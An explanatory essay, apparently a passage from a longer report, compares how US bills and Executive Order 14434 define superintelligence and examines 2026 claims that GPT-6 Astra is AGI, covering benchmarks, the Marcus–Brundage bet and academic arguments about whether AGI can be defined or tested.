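The developer of such a system would have to join an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over materials such as the system's code, training data and weights (the adjustable numbers in the trained network). The developer could not release the system without complying, and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation. The definition of superintelligence applies only to the programme's studies, in which officials would assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and prepare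 options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation.

Training compute is a crude measure of ability, since better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. But a developer can calculate it in advance, and two engineers with the same records should get nearly the same answer. They could argue indefinitely about whether a model matches people in "most domains". The energy secretary could propose a different test, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

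### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter law on 23 September 2026. It would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. In their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, give two definitions, and a system that meets either one is illegal:

- It exhibits, or could easily be modified to exhibit, capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks.
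- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

The definition based on human performance resembles the one in S. 2938, but it leaves out autonomy and self-modification and replaces "most" domains with "a broad range". A system that matched people in 40 out of 100 domains of mental work would not match them in most domains, but it would arguably match them in a broad range.

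Many definitions of AGI therefore describe systems that would be illegal. A "competent" general system on Google DeepMind's scale, which matches the median skilled adult at most mental tasks, would be banned as superintelligence. So would a system that matched the well-educated adult in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, even if it did not exceed that person at anything.

The sponsors may mean something more powerful. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes the banned systems as exceeding human cognitive ability and quotes Sanders warning of a superintelligence that "becomes smarter than human beings". Under that description, a system exactly as good as people at everything would be legal, although the summary would ban it.

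There is a good argument for a low threshold. The sponsors want to prevent superintelligence, and if human-level AI could quickly design something better, a ban that began well above the human level might come too late. But this is a stronger reason to supervise human-level systems than to imprison the people who build them. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and the phrase "a broad range" is open to that challenge. A court would apply the bill itself, though, which may be more precise than the summary.

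The definition based on disempowerment does not require general ability. A narrow system for attacking computer networks might qualify if it could plan and carry out the seizure of a government's communications and weapons. Nobody could test that ability directly, so regulators would have to infer it from smaller experiments. They would also have to decide what "undermining" means, since a program that produces very persuasive political lies might undermine a government without disempowering humanity.

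Sanders and Casar's bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules and begun reviewing models. Companies would have to stop work on their leading models even if those models did not meet the definition of superintelligence. The Associated Press described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

### Executive Order 14434

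On 29 September, six days after Sanders and Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which applies the term to ordinary AI. The order instructs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits.

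The order, which the Hindustan Times printed in full, defines "Super Intelligence" the same way an existing federal statute defines "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's legal analysis summarises the statutory definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, for objectives set by people. The definition includes no point of comparison or minimum level of performance, so a system can qualify even if it performs much worse than a person.

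The order gives the new name to every system the statute covers, but its stated reason fits only frontier systems. Its opening section praises "today's frontier systems" for doing much more than imitating or automating separate parts of human intelligence.

Trump's own explanations were about how the old name sounded. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that he told the United Nations the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The Hindustan Times also connects the change with poor public opinion of AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter limits on AI, and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. AGI researchers chose a new name in the 2000s to separate their work from narrow AI, whereas Trump applied "super intelligence", the name of the most ambitious kind of AI,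 to narrow AI.

The order does not alter existing statutes, regulations or contracts, and according to the Mondaq analysis, federal law covers the same technologies as before. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary technical standards, has announced that it is updating its communications. Companies that sell to the government may have to ask whether an agency that requests "super intelligence" wants anything different from what it used to call AI. State governments can keep using "artificial intelligence", so one product may have two official names.

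A larger change could follow if Congress enacts a definition of "Super Intelligence". The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose one. He must send the proposal to the president but does not have to publish it, so he could meet the deadline without the public knowing.

His task is awkward because the order calls for a definition that reflects the capabilities of frontier systems, which are supposed to justify the name. A definition that includes simple programs would not do that, but if it excludes them, agencies will need another name for them, since the order directs agencies not to use "artificial intelligence". The definition would also have to fit any bill that uses "superintelligence" in the usual sense, because under the order's present meaning a ban on superintelligence would cover satellite navigation.

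In November Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) reports that neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details. The SEC could issue guidance and question companies that ignore it. A binding rule would probably require a formal process, including a cost-benefit analysis, and companies might challenge it in court as a violation of their right to free speech.

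A mandatory rule would also fit badly with the SEC's purpose. It would require a company to describe an ordinary sales forecast as the product of "super intelligence", which would normally risk misleading investors.

### A spam filter, a chess engine and a frontier model

We can compare the three public texts by applying them to a spam filter that learns from examples, the chess engine Stockfish, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

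| System | S. 2938 | Sanders–Casar summary | Executive Order 14434 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Not superintelligence | Not superintelligence | Super Intelligence |
| Stockfish | Not superintelligence | Not superintelligence | Super Intelligence |
| GPT-6 Astra | Open to dispute | Open to dispute, but easier to include | Super Intelligence |

The spam filter predicts which messages are unwanted and moves them out of the inbox, so it makes predictions that influence a virtual environment. Only very simple filters are in doubt. S. 2938 takes its definition of AI almost word for word from the statute behind Trump's order, including a requirement that the technology turn its inputs into models "through analysis in an automated manner". A filter that learns from thousands of labelled messages meets this requirement, but one that deletes every message containing a listed word probably does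 not, so a court might have to decide how much analysis is enough.

Stockfish recommends moves that influence a game, so it also counts as Super Intelligence under the order. Both bills exclude it because it works in only one domain. Its superhuman strength doesn't change either result, because the bills do not count great ability in one field as breadth and the order does not consider ability.

Astra counts as Super Intelligence under the order for the same reason the spam filter does, without any testing. Under Sanders and Casar's summary, a prosecutor would have to show that Astra matches people across a broad range of tasks. GDPval would be useful evidence because it compares a system's work with a professional's. A defence lawyer could answer that GDPval uses assignments already specified by someone else, and that a person with the same job has to do more than complete assignments.

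Astra has a better defence under S. 2938, because the bill's definition covers only systems that meet all three clauses. People still had to intervene in many of the longer tasks that OpenAI gave its research agents, which is evidence against the ability to work alone for long stretches. The self-modification clause would be harder to contest, because a model that can write training code could "potentially" use that code to change itself.

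Both bills' definitions cover what a system could easily become, which helps settle how to test it. Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness than with another. Changing the harness is easy, so a regulator using this test would have good reason to count the higher score.

The regulator would still need to choose which people to compare Astra with. It would be fairly easy to find many subjects in which Astra matches a typical adult, who knows little law or chemistry, but much harder to show that it matches the best lawyers and chemists. S. 2938 and the Sanders–Casar summary both specify only "human" performance, which could refer to either group.

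## Has AGI been reached, and can the question be answered?

In September 2026, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive each said that AGI had arrived, but neither defined it. That February, four academics had made a more careful case that earlier models were AGI, and their critics had replied that good test results are not the same as general intelligence.

### The claims of September 2026

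OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the press briefing that people might look back in a few years and decide that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*). He left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

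He did not say which definition he meant. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from The New Stack in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* found no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials.

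His point about the contract explains why he could speak freely. In April, Microsoft and OpenAI had stopped tying exclusive rights and revenue payments to AGI, so his remark put neither at risk.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was more direct. He congratulated OpenAI and wrote "AGI has arrived" in a post on X, which The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reproduces. The post also mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia processors used to train Astra and another 400,000 "coming online next". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was his second such declaration of the year. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents.

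Both men's companies profit from excitement about AI, which is a reason for caution but does not make them wrong. The lack of a definition is a bigger problem, because nobody can check a claim without one. Huang gave different grounds for his two declarations, so we can't tell whether he applied the same standard both times.

### The academic case that AGI is already here

People made similar claims about much weaker models. In 2023, Microsoft researchers saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 because it could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) gave the most developed version of the argument seven months before Astra, and concluded that the language models of the time already had general intelligence.

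Johnson, who summarised the essay for their university, the University of California San Diego, explains that they define general intelligence by breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. Depth means strong performance within those domains. They then reject several conditions that critics often add:

- **Perfection.** People have false memories and biases, so a machine's mistakes should not disqualify it.
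- **Universal ability.** No person can do every mental task.
- **A human way of thinking.** The brain may be only one of many possible designs for an intelligent system.
- **A body.** The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his disability did not reduce his intelligence.
- **Superhuman ability.** This would be superintelligence.

Instead of choosing one decisive test, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, much as we might judge a person.

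| Tier | Evidence | Their verdict on models in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Reached |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Reached |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not needed, since few people ever make one |

We think of ordinary people as generally intelligent even though most never reach the expert tier. Chen and colleagues therefore think it would be inconsistent to deny general intelligence to a machine that reaches that tier.

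This is a good argument against demanding more ability from a machine than from a person. It is less convincing about how much evidence we need. Someone who wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly learn a new card game, but IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that AI's abilities are not "bundled in the same way". A fair comparison may require more tests of the machine, because each result reveals less about its other abilities.

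*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that this debate has largely ignored psychology, which already has a definition of general intelligence. That definition rests on how scores vary together across many people, a pattern that high scores from a single model can't show.

### Replies to the academic case

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus published a short response in *Nature* and a longer one online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of changing what AGI means. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that success on a set of tests is a much weaker standard.

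The history partly supports them. Early AGI researchers required a system to keep learning during use, and the definition based on breadth and depth leaves out that requirement. But they never agreed on one definition, so there was no single original standard to change.

They also object to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. In an experiment they cite, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could also sort new photographs, but nobody would conclude that they could reason about people in general. In a more recent study, language models and human evaluators often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to withhold judgement and the models gave confident answers.

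These examples support using harder tests more than they support ignoring behaviour. The models' overconfidence is a behaviour, and the researchers found it by giving the models difficult cases. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence in support of their view, although that definition considers only behaviour.

Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, and surveys in which few companies report large returns. These figures depend on how companies use AI as well as what it can do, and much of the research concerns models now several generations old.

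They argue more convincingly that language models struggle with long projects and rely on people to set their tasks and correct their mistakes. Chen and colleagues answer that autonomy is not part of intelligence. Someone who needs a manager can be intelligent, but needing constant correction may mean that a system cannot recognise its own errors, which is a mental weakness.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects on more philosophical grounds. He traces the claim that AGI has been reached to functionalism, the theory that a system has a mind if it functions in the right way. Someone who accepts Searle's Chinese room argument will reject that theory, but most definitions of AGI don't require a machine to have a mind.

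### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which early AGI researchers founded, compared the new claims with the available evidence. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), dated 10 September, notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It also says that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI."

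The society therefore compared Astra with many of the proposed tests. They include the Turing test, Wozniak's coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, the robot student test and several less familiar ones. In the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, a practical test related to Legg and Hutter's measure, places a system in automatically generated environments and allows for systems that think at very different speeds. The society also lists tests of robots, self-driving cars and automated scientific discovery.

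Astra's results come mostly from newer tests:

| Test | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working through a computer's command line | 57.9% |
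| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Difficult academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Completing workflows with many steps | 41.4% |

The society concludes that these results cover several proposed components of general intelligence, but that nobody has directly tested Astra on others. Even for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, the society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra would probably converse at least as well as its predecessors, but it would be unwise to assume the same for every ability, since a new model can be worse than an old one at particular tasks.

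The society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations that describe how fluids move. OpenAI said a more capable internal model had produced the proof and Astra had translated it into a form a computer could check. If the proof is correct, it is impressive evidence about OpenAI's research, but only the translation and checking are evidence about Astra.

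A long list of tests cannot by itself settle whether AGI has been reached, because people must still decide which ones a system has to pass. For example, an AGI with no body would fail the coffee test, but that would not matter to people who exclude physical work from their definition of AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh suggests there will probably never be a single test, because the "G" stands for "general".

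### The Marcus–Brundage test

One proposal on the society's list has a clear pass mark. In December 2024, Gary Marcus made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI's progress. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they chose ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Marcus referred to these tasks again when he responded to Huang.

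| Who can do it? | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description |
| The most accomplished people | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries; convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check |

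Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, with all the money going to charity. At those ten-to-one odds, he would need to be about 91 per cent confident of winning for the bet to break even on average.

A panel of judges will decide. Developers may not use ten completely separate systems for the tasks, but they may adapt a system to each task within reason. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. A system that needed this much adaptation for every new task would not meet the early AGI researchers' requirement to learn without reprogramming.

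The bar of eight is also very high because passing requires at least one thing that hardly any human can do. A system that does everything on the list except the prize-worthy books, screenplays and scientific discoveries completes only seven tasks, so it fails. Chen and colleagues object to this sort of standard, as does a reader commenting below the bet, who describes those three tasks as close to superintelligence.

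Success would therefore be good evidence of AGI, but failure would be weak evidence against it. A machine that matched a typical adult at everything would meet many definitions of AGI, but it would manage only about four tasks and lose the bet.

Some of Astra's results are relevant to the bet. Its performance on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it can learn some new games quickly, though these are much simpler than most commercial video games. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the mathematical task, but the test Marcus and Brundage proposed requires a system to succeed with 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The judges may take months after the end of 2027 to reach a decision.

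### Do later assessments agree?

Two weeks after Astra's release, Musser interviewed three prominent researchers and got three different answers. Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. He argues that predicting text requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He calls language "AGI-complete" for this reason. In people, however, brain damage can destroy language but leave the ability to do mathematics or play chess intact.

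Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, disagrees because current models need so much data and computing power. He expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a human brain and to learn better from less reading. This is a much higher standard than matching people, since the machine would have to learn more efficiently than they do.

Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, says he could do everything it does, only more slowly. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. Yet a system that could do everything a leading researcher can would easily qualify as AGI under most definitions. His remark counts against Astra being AGI only if he means it can do some of his work but not the most creative part.

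In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester declared that AGI had arrived. It divides AGI into four stages, and in the first, "competent AGI" works effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". Most other writers would call such a system narrow AI.

### Astra under one definition from each family

We can get clearer answers by choosing particular definitions. The table uses one from each of the five families. It also includes the lenient definition from *Nature* to show how much results can differ within a family.

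| Family | Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Why? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Not measured | Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and there is no pass mark for AGI |
| Learning-based | ARC Prize: acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | Not measured in full | Astra learns certain games efficiently, but "any skill" covers far more |
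| Ability-based, strict | Hendrycks and colleagues: match a well-educated adult in all ten abilities | Not measured | Their published scores cover GPT-4 and GPT-5, not Astra |
| Ability-based, lenient | Chen and colleagues: breadth and depth comparable to an individual human's | Met | They argue that weaker models already qualified |
| Work-based | OpenAI's Charter: outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Probably not met | Astra still fails many office tasks and most of the workflows in AutomationBench |
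| Legal | The Microsoft–OpenAI terms of October 2025 | Not met | OpenAI made no formal declaration, and no panel verified one |

Of the demanding definitions, the one based on learning is the closest to being met, because Astra beat ARC Prize's human standard for efficiency on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3. But the benchmark's games don't test most human skills, such as learning a language or calming an angry customer.

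Long-term memory would be a good ability to test first under the strict ability-based definition. Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks in every ability, so if Astra can't store new memories, it fails however well it does at mathematics. Testing memory would take one experiment and would be more informative than another mathematics test, because Astra has almost no room left to improve on FrontierMath.

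The work-based verdict is less certain than the percentages suggest. Astra's 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench is the share of workflows it completes. It doesn't show how often Astra beats a person, and people would fail some of the workflows too. To test the Charter's definition, someone would have to give the same representative work to Astra and to people who do it for a living. Astra is certainly closer to meeting that definition than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes.

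The legal terms no longer apply, but they show that a definition can depend on something other than a machine's abilities. Under those terms, Astra could have outperformed everyone at every task and still not have counted as AGI until OpenAI declared it AGI and the panel agreed.

### Is the concept itself at fault?

If the same machine can meet one definition of AGI but not another, perhaps researchers should stop talking about AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that the term creates an illusion of consensus. Two laboratories may both say they are working towards AGI even though one wants to automate office work and the other wants to understand learning. The paper also warns that the promise of a general system lets researchers put off deciding what it is for. It recommends pursuing more specific goals, and several at once.

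This is good advice for choosing research projects, because engineers can test whether they have halved the time doctors spend on paperwork but have nothing to test if the goal is to "make progress towards AGI". But a field can have both specific projects and a broad aim. Cancer researchers run precise trials of particular drugs while also aiming to cure cancer, which is many different diseases.

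The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AGI, unlike the first nuclear explosion, is not a milestone. Everybody could see that the explosion had happened and that the world had changed. But a company could announce AGI without any sudden change in AI's effect on the economy, because businesses take years to adopt new technology. The announcement would not help a government or an employer decide what to do next.

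The reaction to Astra fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. After Brockman and Huang announced the AGI era, people still had to find out what Astra could do in each job. The point about slow adoption applies less well to abilities that matter as soon as one organisation has them. According to Business Standard, OpenAI said Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in Google's V8 browser engine during testing. An attacker with such a system would not have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt it. But this danger comes from a specific ability, so it is a reason to watch for that ability rather than for AGI.

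### Does generality depend on the choice of tasks?

*The Relativity of AGI* makes a mathematical objection. A claim that a system is AGI is incomplete, the paper argues, unless it specifies a set of tasks, how often each kind of task comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. The paper measures generality as an average:

*G* = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with τ drawn from μ

Here A is the system, τ is a task, and μ is the distribution of tasks, which gives how likely each one is. Π is the system's score on a task within the resource budget B, and E is the average over tasks drawn at random from μ.

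Suppose a system succeeds at 95 per cent of desk tasks and 20 per cent of manual tasks, and we require an overall success rate of 80 per cent.

| Distribution | Calculation | Overall success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% desk tasks, 10% manual | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 | 87.5% | Pass |
| 40% desk tasks, 60% manual | 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.20 | 50% | Fail |

Whether a system is "general" depends on the distribution of tasks, even when the system itself does not change. On this view, Huang's statement that AGI has arrived is undefined rather than false, because he did not say which tasks he meant.

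The paper also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop a system from qualifying as AGI. With the average used here, that can happen only to a system that barely passes. If scores run from 0 to 1, shifting 1 per cent of the weight from some tasks to others changes the average by at most 0.01, so the system in the example would still pass comfortably.

A small change to every task is more dangerous. If we reworded every question slightly, a system that depended on familiar wording might fail all of them, even though a person would hardly notice the difference. Quattrociocchi and colleagues criticize language models for this dependence. Testers can reword the questions to find out how serious the problem is for a particular model.

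Another of the paper's results is that no computable procedure can always correctly determine whether a system is AGI. Tests can still provide good evidence, however. The same kind of theorem shows that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever print the number 7, yet programmers test software successfully. If a system succeeded at 970 of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from an agreed distribution, we could be fairly confident that its true success rate was between 96 and 98 per cent. This would be evidence short of proof, which is also what we rely on when we judge surgeons and pilots.

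The main point about distributions is correct, but many useful words are incomplete in the same way. Whether someone is "fit for work" depends on the work, so doctors ask what the job involves. For AGI, the tasks people commonly face are a natural starting point, though someone still has to decide whose tasks to include and how much each should count.

### Can a vague term still be useful?

Defenders of the term can reply that a word does not need a sharp boundary to be useful. No exact height makes a person tall, but a child who grows from 120 to 180 centimetres has clearly become taller. Similarly, GPT-5 was closer to AGI than GPT-4, since it did at least as well in all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues scored and much better in several.

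On this account, we should expect people to disagree when a system gets close to the boundary. Nobody seriously argued in 1997 that Deep Blue was AGI, because it was so far from any reasonable definition. Informed people now disagree about Astra, which suggests that AI has come much closer, although the financial interests of those making the claims also help explain the disagreement.

This is a good defence of using AGI to describe a direction. It explains the dispute over Astra less well, because "tall" involves one measurement and "AGI" involves many. Someone 180 centimetres tall may be a borderline case, but nobody is extremely tall by one reasonable standard and extremely short by another. Astra may be well past the definition used by Chen and colleagues and, if it cannot form lasting memories, well short of the one used by Hendrycks and colleagues. These definitions measure different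 things rather than setting different thresholds on a single scale, and further progress could make Astra's successors much better by one measure without improving them by the other.
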